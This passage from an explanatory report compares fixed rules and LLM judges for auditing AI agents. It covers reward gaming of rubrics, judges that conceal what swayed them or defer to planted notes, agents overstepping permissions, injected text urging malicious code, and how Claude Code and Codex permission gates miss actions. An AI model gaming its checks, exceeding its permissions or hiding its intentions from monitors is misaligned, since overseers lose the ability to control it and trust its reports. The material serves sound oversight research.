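Hardt and colleagues object to keeping checks secret as a defense against gaming, because details may leak, outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions, and regulations sometimes require transparency. The second reason is particularly strong for AI agents trained with reinforcement learning, because an agent that receives a rule's verdict on thousands of attempts can adapt to the rule without reading it.

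Selection also weakens a secret audit. Suppose a company has 20 versions of an agent that all break the same requirement, and a secret audit has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each one. If the audit's errors are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The company could then release that version, sincerely believing that it meets the requirement.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the requirements and keep only the test cases secret, as schools do with exams. Zhao and colleagues did this with their hidden tests, which checked only requirements stated in the specification. The test cases need replacing once developers have used the results to choose between versions.

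Changing the checks during training helps somewhat. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them for reward. A stronger judge then scored the models' answers to separate questions. Late in training, the largest of the three model sizes tested scored on average up to 2 points higher with the method than without it on medical questions, and up to 7 points higher on science questions.

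Rotating the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the ordinary model fell 21.5 points from its peak, and the model trained on half the criteria fell 16.4. Rotation stops a model from relying on one criterion, but every criterion is eventually used, so the model can still score higher by exploiting one that the judge misapplies.

### Separate auditors and fresh human samples

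Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues could detect gaming because they had judges that never supplied the reward. A company can likewise keep one auditor out of training and use it only to measure the results. But then it can't use what may be its best auditor to improve the agent. If it does train on that auditor's verdicts, it needs another independent measure.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the three reviewers' scores (correlations of .91 to .97). With the weak judge, it stopped rising at about the time the reviewers' scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept climbing. Developers can use this likelihood to decide when to stop training, but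 not to determine whether a particular answer is acceptable.

Using several judges adds less protection than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of .21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

10 / (1 + 9 × .21) = 3.5

The most accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors than less accurate ones, even when they came from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would. An exploit that works on one judge may therefore work on most of a panel.

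A rule and a judge are more likely to have different gaps, but how a team combines them matters. Huang and colleagues accepted an answer if either the rules or the LLM accepted it, so the model needed to exploit only the LLM. Requiring both to accept would have blocked those exploits but also brought back all the rules' wrongful rejections.

People can check for gaps that every automated auditor shares. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find judges' common mistakes. Reviewers need to draw new examples regularly while an agent is still in training, because Li found that a judge's error rates can change from one agent to the next. If 5% of the runs that passed contain a missed violation, a random sample of 100 of those runs has a 99% chance of including at least one. At 1%, the chance is 63%, so a clean sample of that size can't rule out a rare exploit.

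## Which verdicts can be inspected and contested

A team whose agent fails an audit may want to dispute the verdict, and so may a customer affected by the agent's decision. Their ability to do so depends on four kinds of transparency: whether they can read the standard in advance, reproduce the verdict, find the evidence for it, and learn the real reasons behind it. A short fixed rule provides all four. A model judge can provide the first three in part, but its written reasons often omit factors that influenced the verdict. Formulas are not always open to challenge either. For example, a Wisconsin court used a risk score with a secret formula when sentencing a defendant.

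### Four kinds of transparency

Suppose the eligibility rule and a model judge both flag the improper refund run, and the agent's developers ask why.

| | Eligibility rule | Model judge that reads every step |
|---|---|---|
| Can they read the standard in advance? | Yes, the code is the whole standard | Partly: they can read the prompt, but not how the model will apply it |
| Can they reproduce the verdict? | Yes, from the trace and the code | Usually, if they still have the same model and prompt |
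| Can they find the evidence? | Yes: a refund at step 5 and no earlier check | Often: the judge names a step, and they can look it up |
| Are the stated reasons the real ones? | Yes, the condition in the code produced the flag | They can't tell from the text |

An auditor can have only some of these properties. A small trained classifier, for example, may be perfectly reproducible but have none of the other three. Advance notice can also let an agent learn to satisfy a published rule without meeting the requirement behind it.

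In a dispute like this one, the evidence matters most. The developers can open the trace, see that no eligibility check comes before step 5, and accept the flag however the judge reached it. The formal checks of Alamdari and colleagues supply such evidence along with the verdict. Evidence helps less when both sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was wrong. If a judge calls a reply about a restocking fee unfair, quoting the reply doesn't show where the line between fair and unfair lies.

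### When it pays to write the standard down

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyzes the choice between them in economic terms. In his account, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards tend to cost more for people to interpret when deciding how to act and for courts to apply. Because a rule is written once and a standard has to be interpreted in every case, rules are less expensive overall when the same situation recurs often.

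The break-even point is the extra cost of writing the rule divided by the saving per case. Suppose the eligibility rule takes $600 of an engineer's time to write and test, then costs almost nothing to run. Compared with a person who reads each trace for $5, the rule pays for itself after 120 refunds. Compared with an LLM judge at 1.5 cents per verdict, roughly what GLM-5.2 cost in Wang and Gao's tests, the rule pays for itself after 40,000. If a person also re-examines one in every hundred of the judge's verdicts at $5 each, the judge's cost rises to 6.5 cents per verdict and the break-even point falls to about 9,200. At that rate, a desk that issues 10,000 refunds a month would recover the $600 within a month. Requests from the executors of customers who have died might come up only ten times a year, so a rule for them would never pay for itself on cost alone.

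Cheap model judges therefore weaken the cost argument for rules, except for very frequent actions. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to what they are about to do. A developer can read the eligibility rule and build an agent that complies. With access to the judge, the developer could also run it on sample traces before release, which nobody could do with a court. But this only gives verdicts on those samples, so the developer still has to guess where the boundary between passing and failing lies.

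Kaplow also separates when a standard's content is set from how detailed it is. Mohammadi's judge has the refund procedure in its prompt, so most of its standard is set before the agent acts. That makes it closer to a rule, in Kaplow's sense, than a judge that decides whether the agent "handled the refund well".

### Whether a judge's reasons are the real ones

A judge's written rationale can be fully consistent with its verdict and still omit the fact that changed the decision. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, makes this distinction. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a model's answer follows from its stated reasons, and it often does. Those tests don't show whether the reasons mention the feature of the recording that changed the decision.

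When model judges evaluate written text, the reasons they give often leave out what influenced their verdicts. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six older models to choose the better of two answers and give a short reason. They labeled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and those of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku by 71 on creative writing. Neither model's reasons ever mentioned the dates. A recent date might be a fair reason to prefer a scientific explanation, but then the stated reason should have included it. Google's Gemma 3 did mention the dates in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but the swap still moved its choices by 37 points.

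Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives an inspector more to read. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 of these models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. When the hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A similar test in 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The method of measurement also matters a good deal, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

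In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked at where the hint appears. In 10,506 answers that followed a hint, words related to it appeared as follows:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its thinking | 55.4% |
| In both its thinking and its visible answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in its visible answer | 0.5% |

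DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored highest in *Lie to Me*, at 89.9%, but in 92.5% of its cases here the hint appeared only in the thinking. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source". A match shows that the model mentioned the hint, not that it admitted following it, and the search would miss paraphrases. The models were also answering exam questions, not auditing agents. Still, a judge's written rationale, like these visible answers, may leave out something that appears in its thinking. A team that wants to contest verdicts later should store the judge's thinking too, where the provider makes it available.

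A model judge can be misled even when it has tools to investigate. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a note falsely claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 rows of a database, as the task required, but still failed the run.

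In 67% to 75% of these wrong reversals by the two Claude models in the test, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. These shares are approximate because another model sorted the cases. A full record of the judge's work would help an appeal in such cases, because it would include the correct evidence as well as the wrong verdict. In the remaining cases, the judge invented support for the note or stopped looking too early, and a reader would have to go back to the agent's trace to discover the problem.

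On appeal, a second judge shouldn't see the first verdict, because a judge shown a mistaken flag may well uphold it. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success did. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

Making the judge collect its evidence first may make its verdicts less sensitive to labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models compare pairs of near-identical summaries under false labels, then revealed the true ones. The models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When they had to quote passages first and score from those quotations alone, they changed 5% to 22%. Part of the improvement probably came from the models declaring ties far more often under this method. A tie was the right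 answer for these pairs, but it isn't an option for an auditor deciding whether a violation occurred.

Developers can also test whether a judge's verdict depended on its stated reason. If a judge's explanation for flagging a run is that the agent promised a free replacement, they can delete the promise from the trace and run the judge again. If the judge still flags the run, the verdict didn't depend on the promise.

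### Long rule books and hidden choices

A six-line fixed rule is easy to read. But a company can publish 600 rules, many of them exceptions to others, and developers may still be unable to predict the verdict on a new trace, just as they would be with a model judge. After a flag, they would be much better off with fixed rules, because they could find the rule that fired, the step that triggered it and the condition it tested.

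Clear rules can also hide a contestable choice about what to check. The eligibility rule never flags an agent that refuses a refund to an eligible customer, so it protects the company's money but not the customer. A dashboard reporting 99.8% compliance would not show these refusals. A customer who was wrongly refused could rerun the rule on every trace and find no errors, because her objection is to the choice of what to measure.

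Recht argues that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that a formal measure leaves out, and that a mechanical procedure takes away their freedom to do so. A model judge with a broader prompt might notice the wrongful refusal. But once somebody points out the gap, the company could also write a second rule to catch refusals that follow a successful eligibility check.

### What Loomis could and could not challenge

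In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a court may use a risk score when only the company that sells it knows how it works. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the majority opinion. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores.

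Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated its method of weighing the facts as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court disagreed. Bradley reasoned that Loomis could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers behind them, including one that gave his number of previous arrests as 12. Loomis could also correct mistakes in the answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

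But he could not examine the weights. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that "few answers were available" when the court repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked. She also cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS, so the secret weights may have added little accuracy.

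The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges can't use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must also include a warning that the weights are secret and that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. Requiring independent reasons limits the scores' influence, but it also means that proving the score wrong would not have changed Loomis's sentence.

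To contest a verdict properly, a person must be able to correct the facts, challenge the step from the facts to the verdict, and reach someone with the power to change the result. Developers who receive only the label "unauthorized refund" and a confidence score have less to work with than Loomis had. They need the trace, the rule or prompt, the model version and the steps that the judge relied on. Publishing an LLM's weights would not help them much, because nobody can read from those numbers how the model weighs a missing check against a polite reply. It would help considerably to let them rerun the judge on an altered trace, whereas Loomis could not resubmit his file with one fewer arrest to see how his score changed.

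### Logs and human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of this material for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and safety components of products such as medical devices. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The organization using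 the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which details a log must contain. A log with tool calls but no messages would let someone recheck the eligibility rule, but not a judge's verdict on what the agent told the customer. Providers also retire models, sometimes within months, so an organization could keep every log for the required period and still be unable to rerun the judge that produced a disputed verdict.

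## Combining rules and judges

Using a fixed rule and a model judge on the same trace can be more accurate than using either alone. The gain depends on whether they miss the same violations and on how the team combines their output. In 2026 experiments, small models that only labeled simple facts, leaving the verdict to a logical rule, beat much larger models that judged whole traces. In another test, using rules to choose which actions a judge should examine cut its token use by more than two thirds, but some violations were missed. Similarly, in coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, fixed rules now clear most actions and a model decides on the rest.

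### When a second auditor helps

In the earlier hypothetical audit, 100 of 10,000 traces contain a violation. The fixed rule detects 60% of violations and flags 0.1% of proper runs, while the model judge detects 90% and flags 5%. This example assumes their errors are independent, so the judge is no more likely to miss a violation the rule missed than one the rule caught.

If the team flags a run when either auditor does, it misses only the violations both miss, which is 40% × 10%, or 4%. Detection rises to 96%, and the false-alarm rate is 5.1%, barely higher than the judge's alone. If the team flags a run only when both auditors do, detection falls to 60% × 90%, or 54%, but the false-alarm rate drops to 0.005%, or one proper run in 20,000.

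| Flagged by | Violations | Proper runs | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Rule only | 6 | 9 | 39% |
| Judge only | 36 | 495 | 7% |
| Neither | 4 | 9,396 | 0.04% |

A team with human reviewers can treat these groups differently. It could accept the 54 or so runs that both flagged almost without checking, and read the 15 that only the rule flagged. Reading those 15 is worthwhile if a miss is at least 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, by the threshold worked out earlier. Reading the 531 runs that only the judge flagged is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 14 times as bad.

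The assumption that the rule and the judge catch violations independently is often wrong. If the judge catches everything the rule catches, flagging on either verdict leaves detection at 90%. If the rule instead catches all ten violations the judge misses, detection rises to 100%. The rule catches 60% of violations in both cases, so its detection rate alone doesn't show whether it is worth adding.

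At Mohammadi's refund desk, the eight rules caught 67% of the inserted faults and the step-checking judge caught 86%. Together they still caught 86%, compared with about 95% if their errors had been independent. The rules caught only 2 of the 43 faults that the judge missed. The other 41 were invented promises, which no rule checked. Even a mediocre rule aimed at promises would have added more than the eight accurate rules did. Adding a second LLM judge can also help less than expected, because LLM judges share many of their errors.

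All this applies only when the rule and the judge check the same requirement. When a team has several requirements, it can assign each one to whichever method checks it better, as Claw-Eval does by using coded checks for safety and an LLM to score written work.

### A model labels the facts and a rule decides

TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) is the system by Alamdari and colleagues in which a model, the labeler, marks simple facts and a formal rule gives the verdict. The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The requirement that every invoice must eventually be paid becomes:

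always (if invoice, then eventually paid)

After each step, the program rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. "Eventually paid" becomes true if a payment happens at this step, and otherwise stays the same. "Always" keeps the whole requirement in force for later steps and adds any obligation that has just arisen.

| Step | Label | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
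|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads a newsletter | None | The original rule |
| 2. An invoice arrives | Invoice | Eventually paid, and the original rule |
| 3. Agent answers a customer | None | Eventually paid, and the original rule |
| 4. Agent pays the invoice | Paid | The original rule |

The verdict is "not yet decided" at every step, because after step 3 the agent could still pay, and after step 4 another invoice could arrive. An auditor therefore has to add to the rule, either by declaring the log closed and counting any leftover "eventually paid" as a violation, or by setting a deadline. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' test rules, an agent in a kitchen may pick up the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. Each rewriting of the formula leaves one step fewer, and the formula becomes false if the time runs out.

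The invoice formula can also miss an unpaid invoice. If two invoices arrive and the agent then pays only one, the label "paid" clears both obligations, because each requires only that "paid" eventually appear. Using a separate label for each invoice number fixes this, much as the refund rule keeps a list of order numbers. A better labeler wouldn't help, since every label in this example is correct.

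If the labels are right, a verdict of "violated" means that nothing the agent does later could satisfy the formula. For a few unusual formulas, the method can leave a case undecided even though it is logically settled. TRAC also stores the labels and each step at which the formula changed, so a developer who disputes a verdict can go straight to the label that produced it.

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on LLM agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal and carried out a science task with a thermometer, all in simulation. The agents had rules to follow, such as delivering package 2 before package 1, and sometimes broke them. Across 40 runs in each environment, TRAC with a small labeler had a higher F1 than the largest models had when they judged the logs without TRAC. The labelers included a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the judges included Google's Gemini 2.5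 Pro, which costs far more to run.

Also giving some of the judges the correct label for every fact at every step did not reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty was evidently combining facts over time. Human experts in the studies of formulas had the same weakness, collecting facts well and combining them badly.

The LLMs labeled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in the science task, 87% to 99% in the kitchen task and only 77% to 79% in the truck task, where the largest model did about as well as the smallest. Even 98% can be too low for a long trace. If a verdict depends on one label at each of 50 steps, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one label is wrong. Many wrong labels would not change the verdict, but a single false "refund issued" label could lead the audit to report a violation that never happened.

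The comparison also favors TRAC because TRAC itself produced the verdicts counted as correct, using perfect labels from code written for each environment. A judge that read an English rule differently from its formula therefore lost points, even if its reading was sensible. The judges also had a demanding job, since in the truck task they had to check 27 rules at every step and report each violation in a single pass. The judge models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best available.

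A separate experiment measured how the distance between events affects LLM accuracy. The traces consisted of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer, so a model couldn't guess the answer from how business processes usually go. It had to determine whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Half of the traces met the condition, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

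The researchers varied the gap between A and B from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance. Frontier models stayed accurate on this simple condition, but their accuracy also declined as the gap grew when the condition allowed 16 alternative sequences of events. Traces with larger gaps were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline. Stating the condition more precisely, or adding the formula, didn't reliably help.

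None of these models could use tools. A current LLM judge that can write and run a short program would probably avoid many of these errors, but code would then again be checking the order of events.

TRAC can also steer an agent during a run. It samples what the agent might do over the next three steps to estimate the risk of a violation. If the risk is too high, it can remind the agent which part of the rule it has yet to satisfy, choose the safest of five alternative actions, or pass the decision to a model instructed only to obey the rules. At least one of these methods reduced violations in every combination of agent and environment without a significant loss in task performance.

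**Models that write the rules.** An LLM can instead turn an instruction into code before the run. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 policies that software projects had written for their coding agents. Of these, 83% concerned files, commands or network activity, which software can observe. The other 17% concerned only how the agent reasons or communicates, such as "Always explain your reasoning before changes."

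In ActPlane, the agent fills in the project details that most of these policies leave out. For example, it reads that it must run the tests before committing a change, finds the command that runs this project's tests, and writes a rule that blocks any commit unless that command has finished without errors. ActPlane also tells the agent why it blocked a commit. On tasks based on the projects' own policies, ActPlane resolved at least twice as many violations as each of four alternatives, including filters on tool calls. The agent could still write the wrong rule, for instance by choosing a command that runs only some of the tests, and ActPlane would then enforce that mistake every time.

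### A rule selects and a model decides

An LLM judge costs money for every action it reads, so a cheap rule can act as a gate, passing only suspicious actions to the judge. The pair then catches a violation only if the gate selects it and the judge flags it, so their detection rates multiply, as they do when both are required to agree.

The rule from the hypothetical audit would be a poor gate, because the pair could detect at most 60% of violations. A gate has to be much broader than a rule that produces verdicts. Suppose a gate selects 95% of violations and 20% of proper runs, and its errors are independent of the judge's. The pair would detect 85.5% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the judge would read only about a fifth of the traces.

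In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) built a gate that checks an agent's actions before they run and selects some for review. Some of its rules match a single risky action, such as a certain kind of shell command. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. An LLM auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reads each selected action along with the recent trace and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones flag the run.

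The same model also wrote the gate's rules. It started from one broad rule, which selected any action that could change something or send information out, and a general prompt for the auditor. In each of five rounds, it studied examples of missed violations and false alarms and proposed revisions to both the rules and the prompt. The researchers accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

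Halving the initial token use is therefore worth five percentage points of detection. The score also gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. That may suit a test set in which half the runs are unsafe. In the audit of 10,000 traces, though, a point of detection is one run and a point of false alarms is 99 runs, so the score would count a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that tunes a gate this way should first set the formula's weights and base rate to match its own situation.

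The final test used 149 runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something harmful. Of these runs, 81 were unsafe. None of the tasks had been used for tuning.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
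| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. If 1% of real runs were unsafe, these rates would mean 9 more misses and about 580 fewer false alarms per 10,000 runs than auditing every action. However, the false alarm estimate is based on only 68 safe runs, of which auditing every action flagged eight and the tuned gate flagged four. On another set, with 33 safe runs, tuning the gate raised the number of false alarms from four to eight.

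The untuned gate's 37% is probably due more to its general audit prompt than to the actions it skipped, since the auditor still examined 6.64 actions per run. A team that adds a gate to an existing judge may therefore need to revise the judge's instructions too.

Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned version missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action:

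- One was an upgrade to a software dependency and another was a call from Python code, and neither matched the gate's keywords.
- One was a final report, which no rule covered.
- Two were clicks in a browser. The benchmark records the number of the element clicked but not its text, so the gate couldn't tell what the agent had clicked.

In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but gave milder verdicts, or too few "suspicious" ones to flag the run. An auditor that examines more actions has more chances to reach the three "suspicious" verdicts needed to flag a run. If only "malicious" verdicts counted, the tuned version would have detected 63.0% of unsafe runs and the full audit 61.7%, so part of the full audit's lead came from the flagging rule.

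Provider safeguards also contributed to the detection rates. Anthropic's safety filters refused some of the audit requests, mostly because the traces contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Of the tuned version's 59 detections, 14 were based only on a refusal. Without such detections, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the full audit's as low as 64.2%. Treating a refusal as a flag is reasonable when the aim is to stop a dangerous action, but a refusal gives a developer no evidence of a violation. The word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots triggered one refusal.

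All three methods would probably do worse on ordinary traces than on this test set. The set includes only runs on which the benchmark's own rule and its LLM judge agreed, which leaves out many of the doubtful cases.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

People can't read every trace, but they can label a sample and use it to correct the judge's totals. Let D be the judge's detection rate, F its false-alarm rate and v the true share of runs with a violation. The judge flags this share of runs:

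flag rate = D × v + F × (1 − v)

For the judge in the hypothetical audit, that is 90% × 1% + 5% × 99%, or 5.85%. A company that reported this as its violation rate would overstate the problem almost sixfold. Solving for v gives the correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen formula, which they use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

v = (flag rate − F) / (D − F)

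With these numbers, v is (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%. The team estimates D and F from the human labels, and v depends heavily on F when violations are rare. The table shows the values of v that the same 5.85% flag rate implies for slightly different estimates of F.

| Estimated false-alarm rate | Implied violation rate |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.2% |
| 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 6% | −0.2% |

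The formula returns an impossible negative rate whenever the judge flags fewer runs than its estimated false alarms alone would produce. People would have to label about 7,300 proper runs to estimate the false alarm rate, F, to within half a percentage point. An error in the detection rate, D, matters much less. If the true D were 80% instead of 90%, the implied violation rate would be 1.1%.

The error rates also have to come from the agent under audit, since Li found that they can differ between agents. A team can avoid borrowing error rates by labeling runs from the audit itself. In the hypothetical audit, the judge flags 585 runs and passes 9,415. If people read all 585, they will find 90 violations, so the violation rate is at least 0.9%. If they then read a random sample of 300 passed runs, they will most likely find none of the ten missed violations. Finding none would imply, with 95%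 confidence, that no more than about 1% of the passed runs, or 94 runs, contain a violation. The overall rate would then be between 0.9% and about 1.8%.

If the same people had read 885 random runs without the judge, they would have found about nine violations and could have placed the rate only between 0.5% and 1.9%. The judge therefore helps a great deal in finding violations and setting a lower bound on the rate, but it helps little in setting an upper bound, because that depends on the runs it passed.

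If the fixed rule's errors are independent of the judge's, six of the ten violations that the judge passed are among the 15 runs that only the rule flagged. Reading those 15 would turn up more missed violations than reading several thousand randomly chosen runs that the judge passed.

The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts, so a company could report a violation rate of 1% with some confidence and still not know which of the judge's 585 flags are right. That is enough for tracking an agent's compliance from month to month, but if a developer disputes a particular flag, someone needs to read the trace.

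### How coding agents divide the work

Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex both put a fixed gate before a model. They list or confine what may run without review and send everything else to the model, so an unforeseen kind of action will usually lead to an unnecessary review instead of a miss. Zhang and colleagues instead listed suspicious actions and let everything else through, so an action that nobody had foreseen ran without an audit.

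Besides harmless actions such as reading files, Claude Code's fixed rules let through any commands that the user has chosen to allow, according to Anthropic. They also allow edits inside the project folder, because people can review those later in the project's version history. The model decides on everything else in two stages:

| Stage | Mistaken blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overstepping actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
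|---|---|---|---|
| Fast yes-or-no answer | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After written reasoning on what the fast stage flagged | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The system also requires agreement, since it blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks and about 11% of the correct ones. It can't catch any bad action that the fast stage missed. Both stages also use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

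In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model judge identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A fixed rule could require approval for every such overwrite, but it would also interrupt users who had clearly asked for one.

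Auto mode did much worse in an independent test built around unclear permissions. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for software operations tasks that made the user's aim clear but not the permitted targets or the acceptable level of risk. According to besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones (19.8%).

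On the actions that reached the model, the miss rate was 70.3%. Together, these figures imply that the fixed rules let through 51 of the 115 missed actions without consulting the model. Even a perfect model behind those rules would have caught only 64% of the unauthorized actions. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the overall miss rate of 81.0% isn't an estimate for everyday use. The study also predates some improvements. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the model more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

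Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the software enforces. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that by default the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. When it needs to do more, a separate agent reviews the request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

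The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It denied 99.3% of cases in which planted text tried to make the agent run malicious code or send data out, but this rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of those users may have approved requests that they should have refused, so the other 0.9% may not all be false alarms. These figures don't cover harm done inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never sees. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

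Users can weaken either gate by adding exceptions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Another 5% allowed every shell command. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Auto mode suspends such rules while it runs, so the commands they cover still go to the model.

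Both products involve people in few routine decisions. Claude Code prompts the user to take over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available. Codex also stops after repeated denials. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers suggests that also having a person approve every command would add little. The testers stopped only six of the planted commands that auto mode missed, so blocking a command whenever either the tester or auto mode objected would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers were clicking through prompts in someone else's project, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

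*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the longer chain of checks that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The chain starts with activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The probes are learned models, so the chain does not start with a fixed rule. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.
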